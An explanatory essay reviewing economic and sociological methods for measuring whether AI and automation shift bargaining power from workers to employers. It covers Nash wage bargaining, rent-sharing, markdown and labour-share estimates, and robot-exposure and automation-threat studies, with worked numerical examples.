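# Measuring how AI deployment shifts bargaining power: the empirical methods and what they have found

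## What bargaining power is, and why a change in wages does not measure it

Bargaining power is a party's ability to secure good terms in a deal. Employers and workers have it to varying degrees, as do platforms and their drivers, or governments and their suppliers. It can come from having good alternatives to the deal, from getting a large share of the joint gains, or from harming the other side by holding out. Economists have mostly studied it through pay, and sociologists through strikes, organisation and control of the workplace. Now that employers and platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out tasks, set pay and supervise people, researchers in both fields are trying to measure whether AI shifts bargaining power from one side to the other.

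Researchers can observe wages, profits, resignations, contracts and stoppages, but not bargaining power itself. Even in the simplest model of a wage bargain, pay can fall or rise without a matching loss or gain in power.

### A wage bargain in numbers

Suppose an hour of a worker's labour brings her employer $40. If the two part company, the best she can do elsewhere is worth $20 an hour to her. That fallback is her outside option. Assume for now that the employer gets nothing if she leaves. Any wage between $20 and $40 then leaves both of them better off than parting, and the $20 in between is the surplus. The standard rule for dividing it bears the name of the mathematician John Nash:

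w = b + s(y − b)

Here w is the wage, y the value of the work, b the outside option and s the bargaining weight, which is the worker's share of the surplus. With y = $40, b = $20 and s = 0.5, the wage is $30 and the employer keeps $10. Suppose the employer then brings in an AI system and the wage falls to $28. At least three different changes could explain the fall. The table shows them, along with a case in which the wage rises.

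| What changed | y | b | s | Wage | Employer's profit per hour | Worker's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | $30 | $10 | 50% |
| Worse outside option | 40 | 16 | 0.5 | $28 | $12 | 50% |
| Smaller bargaining weight | 40 | 20 | 0.4 | $28 | $12 | 40% |
| Less valuable work | 36 | 20 | 0.5 | $28 | $8 | 50% |
| More valuable work, smaller bargaining weight | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | $32 | $18 | 40% |

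Payroll records show the same $2 cut in all three cases. In company accounts, profit per hour falls to $8 if the work has lost value, but rises to $12 if the worker's position has weakened, whether because her outside option got worse or because her bargaining weight shrank. To tell those last two cases apart, a researcher needs to know what the worker could have earned elsewhere. If she could have earned $16, she still gets half of a surplus that has grown to $24. If she could still have earned $20, she now gets $8 of a $20 surplus.

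In the bottom row, the worker's pay rises while her bargaining power falls. She earns $2 more than before, but the employer earns $8 more, so her share of the surplus drops from a half to two fifths.

The wage as a share of the value of the work does not measure bargaining power either. If y rises to 50 and nothing else changes, the wage becomes $35 and its share of the value falls from 75 to 70 per cent, although the bargaining weight is the same. The share falls because the outside option did not grow along with the value of the work.

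### What counts as an outside option

The missing number is b, and economists do not agree on what it is. The usual textbook answer is a spell of unemployment on benefits, followed by another job. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested that answer with four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for workers in some earnings bands but not others. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed in a more affected and a less affected group over the same period. They assumed a bargaining weight of 0.1, in line with studies of how far wages follow a firm's productivity. With that weight, the Nash rule implies that an extra dollar of benefits should raise the wages of people in work by 24 to 48 cents. The actual rise was under one cent, and the preferred estimates rule out anything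 above three cents.

One explanation is that employed people bargain with rival job offers and do not think of unemployment as their fallback. That may be right for many of them, but Jäger and colleagues also found very little response among people hired straight out of unemployment, who have no rival job to bargain with. Another possibility is that neither side expects the other to walk out, so the real threat in a pay negotiation is delay and the result depends on how well each side can endure a dispute.

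Skillman (2022), in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, points out that outside options are commonly used as the "threat point" in Nash's formula, the payoff each side gets in a disagreement, but that neither of the two established justifications for the formula permits this. In one well-known family of models, an outside option works only as a floor. Suppose the worker and the employer earn nothing while they argue and would otherwise split the $40 evenly, so she gets $20. A rival offer of $15 changes nothing, because nobody believes she would take it, while a rival offer of $25 lifts her wage to $25. If pay works like this, AI could eliminate many alternative jobs and lower pay only for workers whose rival offers had been good enough to raise it.

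Some researchers estimate the bargaining weight without measuring outside options. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, fitted a version of the Nash wage equation to company data and found an average weight of 17 per cent in US manufacturing and 25 per cent in French manufacturing. The US figure peaked at about 34 per cent in the 1980s and fell below 15 per cent in the 2010s. Mengano assumed that everyone in a given industry in a given year has the same outside option, and used statistical controls for industry and year to account for it. That assumption may be tolerable for sixty years of manufacturing data, but it suits AI badly, because a new system can worsen the outside options of a firm's translators without affecting those of its electricians. Mengano attributes only a small part of the decline to technology, on evidence the paper describes as suggestive, and the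 data end in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. Rent-sharing elasticities, which express how many per cent wages rise when profit or value added per worker rises by one per cent, also leave outside options unmeasured.

### When the employer simply sets the pay

Many workers never bargain and simply accept or reject the wage an employer offers. Economists analyse this situation as monopsony, a word that Joan Robinson introduced in 1933 for a market with a single buyer and that is now used more broadly. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define an employer's monopsony power by how many workers it would lose if it alone cut its wage. In a perfectly competitive market, according to NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, a 10 per cent cut would eventually drive every worker to a competitor. Most estimates that Caldwell and colleagues collected imply far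 smaller losses. The median elasticity is about 2, so a firm that cut its wage by 10 per cent would lose around a fifth of its staff.

This can happen even in a town with more than one factory. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, list the ordinary difficulties of changing jobs: finding and applying for a new one, changing commute, child care and health insurer, and leaving colleagues behind. Workers also know about only a few of the jobs they could do. Their readiness to leave restrains the employer. Economists often measure it with the separation elasticity, the percentage change in the rate at which workers leave when the wage rises by one per cent. With further assumptions, they convert that into a markdown, the gap between what an extra worker brings in and what she earns, as a share of her wage.

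An employer can have monopsony power and not use it. A minimum wage may force a firm to pay its workers everything they bring in, which prevents it from using its power unless the law changes. Norms inside a company can have a similar effect. Caldwell and colleagues cite research on companies that began to hire managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more people quit, profits rose and productivity did not change. They interpret this as the new managers using power the firms already had. Pay-setting software could plausibly also lead employers to use more of their existing power, so wages might fall after it arrives even if workers can leave as easily as before.

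Workers leave power unused as well. Caldwell and colleagues describe evidence from Germany that most firms were willing to pay different amounts to people they considered equally productive, but that many workers did not negotiate even when they had an outside offer.

### Power from position and from organisation

Sociologists start instead with what workers can disrupt and whether they can act together. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes structural power, which workers have simply because of their position in the economic system, from associational power, which comes from forming unions, works councils, parties and other collective organisations.

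The sociologist Beverly Silver then divided structural power into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or another source of income, and is close to what economists mean by a good outside option. Workplace bargaining power comes from a worker's position in production. Selwyn (2007), in *Workers’ power under global capitalism*, retells Silver's example of the car industry, where workshops make components for immediate assembly. A few workers in one workshop can stop the whole factory, and then other factories. These workers may have no better job to go to, but they have power because a stoppage is costly, and a study that measured only their outside options would miss that power.

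Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018) stress in *The Power Resources Approach* that workers need some skill and organisation to use structural power. They also add two further sources of power. Institutional power rests on legal rights and established procedures, and societal power comes from allies and from winning public arguments. Institutional power can outlast the others for a while, so a union contract may still look strong when the workers behind it could no longer win the same terms.

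Control over work is separate from pay. Wright distinguishes conflicts in the market, in politics and in production, where disputes are typically about technology and how people do the job. If software starts to set the pace of a warehouse shift, workers lose some control over their work even if their hourly pay is unchanged. Wright also argues that, beyond a certain level of organisation, workers' power can raise profits, for example because people with secure jobs accept new technology more readily. This argument rests on a theoretical model with illustrations rather than a systematic test, but it is a reason not to treat healthy profits as proof that workers have little power.

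### How AI could shift the balance

The most familiar route is replacement. Some workers earn a rent, meaning pay above the least they would accept to stay in the job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that rents raise the cost of labour to the firm above its cost to society, so firms automate high-rent tasks first, other things equal. Workers with high rents would then be the most likely to lose them. Those who remain could still gain if their work becomes more valuable or if production now depends on a few people who can keep the system running.

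A machine can also lower wages without anyone buying it. Leduc and Liu (2019) model how automation erodes workers' bargaining power in this way in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. In the earlier example, suppose the employer also has a fallback, a machine that could do the job and leave the firm $10 an hour after costs. The surplus from keeping the worker shrinks from $20 to $10, and an even split lowers her wage from $30 to $25, even though she still does all the work.

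Some employers pay well because managers can rarely tell who is slacking, and a good wage makes workers unwilling to risk losing the job. Better monitoring lowers the wage needed to do this. In a simple model by Caldwell and colleagues, working hard costs the worker c, slacking gets her fired with probability P, and she works hard only if the wage is at least b + c/P. If b = $20, c = $2 and P = 0.2, the firm has to pay $30. If monitoring software doubles P to 0.4, $25 is enough. Someone applying the Nash rule would see a fall in the bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.25, although no bargaining has taken place.

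A firm that offers everyone the same rate does so partly because it cannot tell who would work for less, and this benefits workers with poor alternatives. Davis (2024), in *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, notes that firms can train AI systems to predict the wage a job seeker might accept. An employer with a good prediction could offer each applicant little more than that. Some workers could gain, however. A firm with a single rate limits its hiring because attracting one more person means raising everybody's pay, and individual offers remove that reason to hire less. People with strong alternatives might also get more than the common rate.

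What each side knows affects more than pay offers. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) deals with a firm that does not know which tasks its workers mind doing. To find out, it may have to give some of them a more favourable mix of tasks, an advantage that economists call an information rent. A system that inferred those preferences from workers' behaviour could remove that advantage. Workers may also learn more about the firm, such as what colleagues earn or how an app calculates their pay.

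AI can also help the weaker side directly. Davis suggests that job recommendations could steer workers towards better openings. In the framework of Caldwell and colleagues, each extra employer a worker seriously considers tends to make her more willing to leave, which limits her present employer's power over her. An assistant that tells her the going rate and drafts a counter-offer could help the many people who never negotiate. Direct help is the route most likely to strengthen workers. Replacement, monitoring and better information can help either side, though the threat of replacement mostly favours the employer.

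Bivens and Zipperer think that such lists put the emphasis in the wrong place. Their example is the electronic recorder in long-haul trucks, which was introduced to check that drivers took their legally required rest. Companies now use it to avoid paying for time when the cargo is not moving, but the same record could prove that a driver had spent hours queueing at a port, for which many drivers are not paid. They argue that the use depends on who already has power, and they guess that the far stronger truckers' union of the 1950s would have kept the device out altogether. The example suggests comparing the same tool in organised and unorganised workplaces. The technology still has an effect of its own in their model of monitoring, where cheaper surveillance leads firms to rely less on high wages at any given level of worker organisation.

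### Exposure, adoption and threat

Studies of these routes often report the effect of "AI", a label that covers three different causes: exposure, adoption and threat. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it, and researchers can compute it from job descriptions. AI adoption is actual use by a worker or a firm, which researchers measure with surveys or usage records. Threat is the prospect of replacement as it enters a negotiation, and it depends on what the employer could credibly do and on what the workers believe. Measuring threat requires evidence about beliefs, or about what people said and conceded at the bargaining table.

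Confusing the use of a machine with the threat of its use can hide a large effect. Suppose half the firms in an industry install the machine from the example above, and the other half could install it but don't. If pay falls from $30 to $25 an hour at all of them, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would show no difference, even though every worker has lost $5 an hour. A comparison of exposed with unexposed occupations might detect that loss, but it could not show whether use or threat had caused it.

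Exposure scores miss algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. A warehouse picker may work under it all day while doing hardly any task that a language model could take over. Adoption figures can miss it too. Davis pointed out in 2024 that the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey had in some years asked firms about their use of AI in producing goods and services, but not in hiring and firing.

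## Company accounts: how revenue is divided between workers and owners

Economists use tax returns, company accounts and payroll records to build three measures of how a firm's revenue is divided between workers and owners. AI could shift any of these measures without changing any worker's bargaining weight.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-sharing elasticity | Percentage change in wages ÷ percentage change in profit or value added per worker | Accounts matched to pay records over several years, plus an outside event that moved profits | Other forces move profits and wages together |
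| Markdown | (Revenue from an extra worker − her wage) ÷ her wage | Output, wage bill, materials and capital for many plants | Labour-saving technology can look like employer power |
| Labour share | Total pay ÷ value of output | National or company accounts | The mix of firms and the amount of equipment change it too |

### Rent sharing: what happens to pay when a firm does better

The simplest approach is to check whether pay rises faster at firms whose results are improving. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies that do this with records matching workers to their employers. The elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.15, meaning that wages rise by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent when value added per worker (sales minus the cost of materials and services the firm buys) rises by 10 per cent.

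These numbers are hard to interpret because whatever improved the firm's results may also have changed wages directly. In a boom, every firm in the area competes for staff, so pay rises even at firms that don't share their gains with workers. A change in working conditions can also look like sharing. If a firm becomes a nicer place to work, people will accept lower pay there. The firm then expands, the extra output lowers its prices, and revenue per worker falls along with pay. A popular new manager can make a firm seem to share less than it does, by raising productivity while making people willing to work for less.

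Researchers look for an event that changes one firm's profits but not the going wage. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019) used rulings by the US patent office in *Who Profits from Patents?*. They linked first-time patent applications to tax records for 9,732 firms, with a median of 17 employees. They then compared firms whose application the office initially allowed with firms in the same technical field and application year whose application it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling.

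Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues used stock-market reactions to listed companies' patents to predict each application's value from its characteristics. For the bottom four fifths of applications, an allowance had no detectable effect on profits or pay, as one would expect if the rulings were close to random. For the top fifth, operating profit and wages together rose by about $12,400 per worker per year, and wages alone by about $3,700, so workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar. At these firms' average pay and profits, that corresponds to an elasticity of wages with respect to combined profit and wages of 0.35. Estimating the elasticity from the same data without using the patent rulings gives 0.19.

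The review by Card and colleagues used value added. With that measure, Kline and colleagues estimate 0.15 without the rulings and 0.47 with them, so ordinary comparisons may understate rent sharing by a lot. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 90 per cent confidence interval around the 29-cent estimate runs from 10 to 57 cents, and a statistical test could not rule out that the two methods were estimating the same number.

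Gains also varied among workers around this average. Employees who were already at the firm when it applied, and who stayed, received about 61 cents per dollar. The researchers detected no gain for new hires. Among those who stayed, the gains went mainly to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, and men gained much more than women.

The result for new hires is awkward for models in which each worker and employer split the surplus when they first meet. Kline and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which experienced staff are expensive to replace and the firm pays them extra so that they stay:

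extra pay = θ × cost of replacing the worker

Here θ is a fraction that depends on how much a pay increase improves retention. They estimate it at about 0.73, and put the cost of replacing one worker at roughly a new hire's annual earnings. The firm sets this wage by itself, but the equation has the same form as the Nash rule, with θ in place of the bargaining weight, so a rent-sharing regression cannot distinguish wage-setting by the firm from bargaining.

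In this model, AI could also hurt experienced workers without changing θ, the measured rate of sharing. If a system let new hires do within a week what used to take them a year to learn, the cost of replacing a veteran would fall sharply, and so would her extra pay.

The elasticity can even rise when a worker's bargaining position worsens, so a higher elasticity doesn't necessarily mean that workers have gained. Under the Nash rule, it equals s × y/w, the bargaining weight times the ratio of the value of the work to the wage. In the earlier example of a worker who produces $40 an hour and earns $30, that is 0.67. If her outside option worsens and her wage drops to $28, the elasticity rises to 0.71, because a given increase in the value of her work still raises her wage by the same number of cents, which is a larger percentage of the lower wage. If her wage instead drops to $28 because her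 bargaining weight has shrunk, the elasticity falls to 0.57.

Applying the method to AI requires an outside decision about which firms get it, like the patent office's decisions on applications. Firms choose whether to buy AI, and those that do may already be growing faster or have better managers. Comparing firms that narrowly qualified for an AI subsidy with those that narrowly missed it might work. Even then, if the confidence interval were as wide as the patent study's, the comparison could not detect a drop from 29 cents to 20.

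### What the Austrian reforms imply for the Nash rule

The Nash rule is equivalent to w = sy + (1 − s)b, where w is the wage, y is what the worker produces, b is her outside option and s is her bargaining weight. If she gets a share s of each extra dollar she produces, she must also get a share 1 − s of each extra dollar in her outside option. When the bargaining weight is low, wages should therefore follow outside options closely. With a weight of 0.1, an extra dollar in the outside option should add 90 cents to the wage.

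Unemployment benefits are only part of that option, since most people who lose a job find another. Jäger and colleagues therefore predicted a smaller wage response to the Austrian reforms described earlier, but even this prediction was many times the actual rise. The obvious way to get so small a response from the rule is to set s close to one, which means workers take almost the whole surplus, but the rent-sharing estimates of s are far lower.

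So the rule cannot fit both sets of evidence if unemployment is the fallback. The 29 cents in the patent study is still a fact about pay and profits, but an economist cannot use it as s in the formula to forecast what happens to wages when AI removes some of a worker's alternatives. The Austrian result does not show that such a loss would be harmless, either, because the reforms changed benefits and left rival employers in place. AI may weaken outside options mostly by reducing the number of employers who want a particular skill.

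### Markdowns from estimated production functions

To calculate a markdown, economists need to know how much revenue one more worker would bring in, which company accounts don't record. They estimate it from a production function, an equation that relates a plant's output to its labour, materials and capital. The key numbers are output elasticities, which measure the percentage increase in output when the plant uses one per cent more of an input.

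Materials serve as the benchmark. The method assumes that plants can adjust their purchases freely and have no power over the price they pay for them. Any gap between what materials add to output and what they cost must then come from the plant's power over its customers. If labour shows a larger gap, the method attributes the difference to power over workers. The formula is:

revenue from an extra worker ÷ wage = (labour elasticity ÷ materials elasticity) × (materials bill ÷ wage bill)

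For example, a plant might spend $50 million on materials and $20 million on wages, with elasticities of 0.5 for materials and 0.3 for labour. The ratio of the labour elasticity to the materials elasticity is 0.6, and the ratio of materials spending to wages is 2.5. Multiplying them gives 1.5, so an extra worker brings in 1.5 times her wage, and the markdown is 50 per cent of the wage.

In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) applied this approach to administrative data on US manufacturing plants. The average ratio was 1.53, a markdown of 53 per cent, so workers earned 65 cents of each additional dollar they generated. Their measure for the whole sector fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has risen sharply since.

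A worker's bargaining weight is her share of the surplus, which depends on what she could earn elsewhere, so the 65 cents alone does not determine it. She has captured an eighth of the surplus if she could get 60 cents elsewhere, and half if she could get 30. A markdown also does not show where the employer's power comes from, and Yeh and colleagues describe their paper as agnostic on that question.

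The elasticities are the weak point because they are hard to estimate. Productive plants make more and also buy more inputs, so a plain regression of output on inputs overstates the effect of the inputs by including the effect of good management. Researchers usually address this by using materials purchases as a proxy for productivity, which they can't observe directly. This assumes that managers know how productive their plant is and order materials accordingly.

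Most datasets record revenue, not physical output, so a plant that charges high prices looks like one that produces a lot. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) gives a formal argument that such data identify neither the production function nor productivity. Markdowns are partly protected from this problem because the plant's pricing power scales the labour and materials elasticities by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. But the researcher must still control for productivity to estimate both elasticities properly. Using actual prices for some French manufacturers, Mengano found a correlation of over 90 per cent between estimates from revenue and estimates from quantities. This is reassuring about how firms rank, but less so about the level of the estimates.

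For AI, the more serious objection is that plants differ in technology. Suppose the plant in the example automates part of its work, so that its true labour elasticity falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and its wage bill from $20 million to $13.3 million, with everything else unchanged. The correct ratio is still 1.5, because workers' pay has not changed relative to what they bring in. A researcher who assigns every plant in the industry the same elasticity of 0.3 will calculate 2.25 and report that the markdown has risen from 50 to 125 per cent.

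This may be one reason why careful studies of the same sector disagree. Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, also used census data on US plants and estimated that the ratio doubled from 1 in 1972 to 2 in 2014. The other team found that employers' power over wages fell in the 1980s and 1990s, while Kirov and Traina found that it rose over the whole period. Kirov and Traina allowed the production function to change over time, which accounts for technical change that affects all plants alike, but not necessarily for a few plants automating ahead of the rest. Until economists can explain why the two series differ, a rise in markdowns after AI adoption would be weak evidence that employers had gained power.

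### Mengano's estimates and the test of technology

Mengano's estimates of the bargaining weight also depend on a production function, which he uses to work out what an extra worker adds at each firm. Because wages and productivity can influence each other, he uses the previous year's productivity to predict the current year's.

Besides the US decline described earlier, he found that the bargaining weight in French manufacturing fell from about 40 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 20 per cent in 2019. The French figures come from records that cover most of the private economy, while the US figures come from listed manufacturers that chose to publish their wage bills. Those manufacturers had 21,000 employees on average, compared with 5,000 at the listed manufacturers that did not, so the US trend describes very large companies.

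To test the role of technology, Mengano divided French firms by whether they used enterprise resource planning software, which manages things like orders, stock and accounts in one system.

| Bargaining weight in France | 2008–12 | 2013–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the software | 31% | 25% |
| Firms without it | 34% | 27% |
| Share of firms with the software | 43% | 49% |

Workers' bargaining power was slightly lower, by three percentage points, at firms with the software than at firms without it, but it fell at both kinds of firm. The spread of the software explains almost none of the decline. Six per cent of firms adopted it, which accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of a total fall of nearly 7.

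That is good evidence against the explanation that workers lost power because their own employer installed this kind of system, but we can conclude little from it about technology in general. Much of the fall in the French series, which starts in the 1990s, came before the software data begin in 2008. The comparison would also miss any loss of power from the mere threat of automation, and office software from 2008 is a poor proxy for AI.

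Mengano also breaks the weight down by occupation. Between 1996–2003 and 2011–18 it fell from 32 to 18 per cent for people in abstract jobs, which involve judgement and specialist knowledge, but only from 12 to 9 per cent for people in routine jobs, the traditional targets of automation. This does not fit the idea that machines took bargaining power from routine workers. Mengano mentions technological change as one possible reason for the losses in abstract jobs, but does not test it.

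### The labour share

The labour share is the easiest of the three measures to calculate but the hardest to interpret. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage, puts it at 52.8 per cent of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the series, routinely revises its quarterly figures.

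Workers' share of revenue also falls when productivity grows faster than their outside options, as in the earlier wage example, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that workers have lost bargaining power.

Shifts in output between firms also change the overall labour share. If a consultancy pays out 70 per cent of its output in wages, a data-centre operator pays out 40 per cent, and each produces half of the total, the overall labour share is 55 per cent. If the data-centre operator then grows to produce 70 per cent of the total, the share falls to 49 per cent, even though no employment contract has changed.

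Equipment that wears out quickly has a similar effect. The official series measures output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete capital. When businesses spend more on chips they must replace every few years, a larger part of output goes to replacing them, and the labour share can fall without owners getting any richer.

The aggregate alone is not enough to attribute the 2026 figure to AI. Labour shares in rich countries had been falling for decades before generative AI, and there is no US economy without AI to use as a comparison. Some researchers cited by 凤凰网 blame the long decline on automation and expect AI to speed it up. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in the same report, says there is still no convincing evidence of a significant AI effect on wages in any industry or group. A large national effect would be surprising if nobody could find one in any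 industry or group, though small effects in many places might go unnoticed for a while.

Even economists who agree that falling bargaining power lowered the labour share disagree about how. In Mengano's model, weaker workers are cheaper to employ, so firms advertise more jobs and unemployment falls. When he feeds in the fall in the US bargaining weight since the 1980s, the labour share falls by 8 per cent of its initial level, against 9 per cent in the data. *Endogenous Bargaining Power and Declining Labor Compensation Share* reverses the order. Vacancies per job seeker decline first, which reduces workers' bargaining power by about 15 per cent, and the labour share then falls. Both models can reproduce a falling labour share, even though the job market tightens in Mengano's and slackens in the other. Mengano's model also relies on a Nash rule with unemployment benefits as the fallback, an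 assumption that the Austrian evidence contradicts.

### Technology or institutions?

Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, consider the search for a technological cause mostly a distraction. They argue that American workers lost ground after 1979 because unions declined, the federal minimum wage lost value and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. They point out that most workers got healthy pay rises in the late 1990s, even as the internet spread and productivity growth picked up, and argue that this happened because unemployment had finally fallen low enough.

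They also object to how economists arrived at the technological explanation. Many studies assumed a competitive labour market, in which only supply or demand can change relative wages. Supply is easy to count, so researchers treated any wage change that supply didn't explain as a shift in demand and attributed it to computers. If employers have power to set pay, the same wage data are equally consistent with weaker unions or a lower minimum wage.

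This second point is strong, and it applies to anyone who concludes from falling wages in an occupation that AI must have reduced demand for that work. The late 1990s are weaker evidence because they show that wages can rise during rapid technical change, but not what wages would have been without the technology. Bivens and Zipperer also measure technology by productivity growth, which would miss a tool that helps an employer pay workers less without increasing output.

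Some evidence for institutional causes comes from job moves. In *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) find that workers have fewer chances to move to better jobs, and link this to greater employer concentration and to noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. They estimate that these changes reduced real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points a year, about a third of the slowdown since 1980. Most of the effect came from employers setting lower wages, and the rest from workers making fewer moves to better-paying firms.

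Kirov and Traina's results instead link markdowns to technology. Markdowns grew along with information technology and with indirect signs of automation and modern management. Within local labour markets, they did not grow faster where employers became more concentrated. In their estimates, the revenue workers generated began to grow faster, and wages did not keep up. But testing concentration does not rule out a role for the other disputed institutions, unions and the minimum wage. The link with technology would also appear if the method mistook labour-saving equipment for employer power.

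Another reply to Bivens and Zipperer is that the two causes work through each other. They partly agree, writing that employers with excess power often use new technology to claim more of a firm's output. Acemoglu, as quoted by 凤凰网, similarly says that because the United States has a fluid job market and a weak safety net, AI may affect workers there more through lower wages than through lost jobs. The same software could have different effects in a country where people can afford to refuse a bad job offer.

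When causes interact like this, it may be impossible to say how much of a loss each one caused. The worker described earlier earns $30 an hour, and her pay falls to $25 once her employer could replace her with a machine. If a union contract guarantees her $30 whatever machines are available, she loses the $5 only if the machine becomes available and the contract lapses. A study of workplaces without contracts would correctly attribute the whole $5 to the machine, while a study of workplaces with the machine would, also correctly, attribute the whole $5 to the loss of the contract.

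Either restoring the contract or removing the machine would get her the money back. Bivens and Zipperer prefer remedies like restoring the contract because they think governments know how to support unions and keep unemployment low, but have almost no ability to manage how each workplace uses AI. Company accounts cannot settle whether that judgement about governments is right.

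## Automation studies: adopted machines, threatened machines and lost wage premiums

Industrial robots reached factories decades before generative AI reached offices, and many studies use counts of robots by industry, which go back to 1993, to estimate how automation affects pay. But a machine that takes over part of a job reduces demand for the people who did it, and lower demand cuts wages even where nobody bargains. To detect an effect on bargaining, a study has to find something that a fall in demand alone would not produce.

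### The robot-exposure design

Firms choose whether to buy robots, just as they do with AI, so comparing wages at firms with and without robots would be misleading. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed the usual solution in 2020. They compared regions, and predicted how many robots each would get from how quickly its industries were adopting them in other countries.

Suppose carmakers abroad add 50 robots per thousand workers and food producers add 2. In a town where a fifth of the workforce builds cars and the rest makes food, predicted exposure is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 robots per thousand workers. In a town where 2 per cent build cars and the rest make food, it is about 3. The researcher then checks whether wages and employment fell more in the first town.

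Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, applied this design to 722 American commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most people live and work. They combined each zone's 1970 mix of industries with robot numbers from five European countries that had adopted robots earlier than the United States, and subtracted the robots that an industry would have bought simply because its output grew. Like the original study, they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2 per cent. Hourly wages fell by about 2.5 per cent.

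Azar and colleagues used robot adoption in Europe as a proxy for advances in technology that American employers could use but did not cause. Their estimates are right only if no other shock hit the exposed regions over the same years. A worldwide slump in car sales would violate this assumption because it would affect both robot purchases in Europe and pay in American car towns. They controlled for Chinese import competition and the share of routine jobs, among other things, but controls cannot rule out every such shock.

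Regional exposure also mixes adoption with threat. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, treats it as a measure of threat, arguing that threats depend more on automation across a region than on what one firm has bought. In 2018 only about 7 per cent of German manufacturing plants used robots, so workers in an exposed district might well work at a plant without any. Pay at such a plant could fall because managers could now credibly threaten to replace workers, but it could also fall without any threat, because workers laid off elsewhere were applying for the same jobs.

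Studying only the firms that adopt robots would not isolate the effect of adoption either. Byambasuren cites research on Dutch firms in which automation took five years to displace workers. During that time, those workers may have been bargaining under the threat of displacement.

### An unused option to automate

Leduc and Liu's *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* models the threat of automation across the whole US economy. Each quarter, a firm with an open job learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, and if nobody suitable turns up, it can consider automating again next quarter. This option makes an unfilled job more valuable to the firm when automation is attractive. The firm falls back on that value if wage talks fail, so a better chance of automating lowers the pay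 even of workers whom no machine ever replaces.

In a boom, competition for staff pushes wages up, but automation also becomes more attractive, which limits the rise. Firms then hire more than they would if wages rose freely. Leduc and Liu offer this as an explanation for why unemployment and vacancies fluctuate far more than standard models predict, given how little wages move. They describe the effect as a loss of workers' bargaining power, but it comes from a change in the employer's outside option, while the bargaining weight stays at 0.5.

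Leduc and Liu set most of the model's parameters in advance, including the bargaining weight, the rate at which jobs end (10 per cent a quarter) and how easily machine-made goods can replace worker-made ones. They then chose three cost parameters, and the size and persistence of random shocks, so that the model matched US unemployment, vacancies, wage growth and productivity growth from 1985 to 2018 as closely as possible. They built the automation threat into the model's equations and inferred its strength from these four series, none of which measures automation or records what was said in pay negotiations.

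The fitted model implies that firms automate 9.6 per cent of unfilled jobs each quarter, or about 38 per cent a year. Leduc and Liu check this against a survey in which about 30 per cent of US workers were at firms that use advanced technology to automate tasks. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a yearly rate for unfilled jobs and the second is the share of workers whose employer has automated something.

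Leduc and Liu's main result comes from a simulation they label "no automation threat", in which the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuates 36 per cent less, relative to wages, than in the full model. This simulation holds the probability of automation constant at its average level rather than setting it to zero. The 36 per cent therefore measures the effect of changes in the threat over the business cycle, not how much the threat lowers wages on average. Cutting the bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.3, or raising unemployment benefits, closes about half of the gap between the two simulations without any change in the threat.

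Leduc and Liu's industry data provide a better test of whether a plain fall in demand explains lower wages. They compared industries where machines could do many of the tasks with industries where machines could do few, over a period when computers became cheaper. In the more automatable industries, cheaper computers were associated with more vacancies, lower unemployment and lower wages. A plain fall in demand would have reduced vacancies and raised unemployment. The pattern fits the model, in which the option to automate encourages firms to create jobs but holds down pay.

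The estimated wage effect is small, though. If computer prices halved, pay in the most automatable industry would fall by only about 0.06 per cent relative to the least automatable one in the same quarter. In the model, the effect builds over time and eventually reaches about 3 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on exactly how slowly wages adjust. Controlling for unionisation makes the estimate larger but no longer statistically significant, perhaps partly because the union data start only in 2000. Average pay can also fall when an industry hires many new, lower-paid recruits, even if no individual worker has lost bargaining power.

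### Wages in automatable occupations

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Arnoud concluded that the threat of automation lowers wages even when employers do not adopt the technology. The effect was stronger in more unionised labour markets, and the threat also reduced the extra pay that comes with experience in an occupation.

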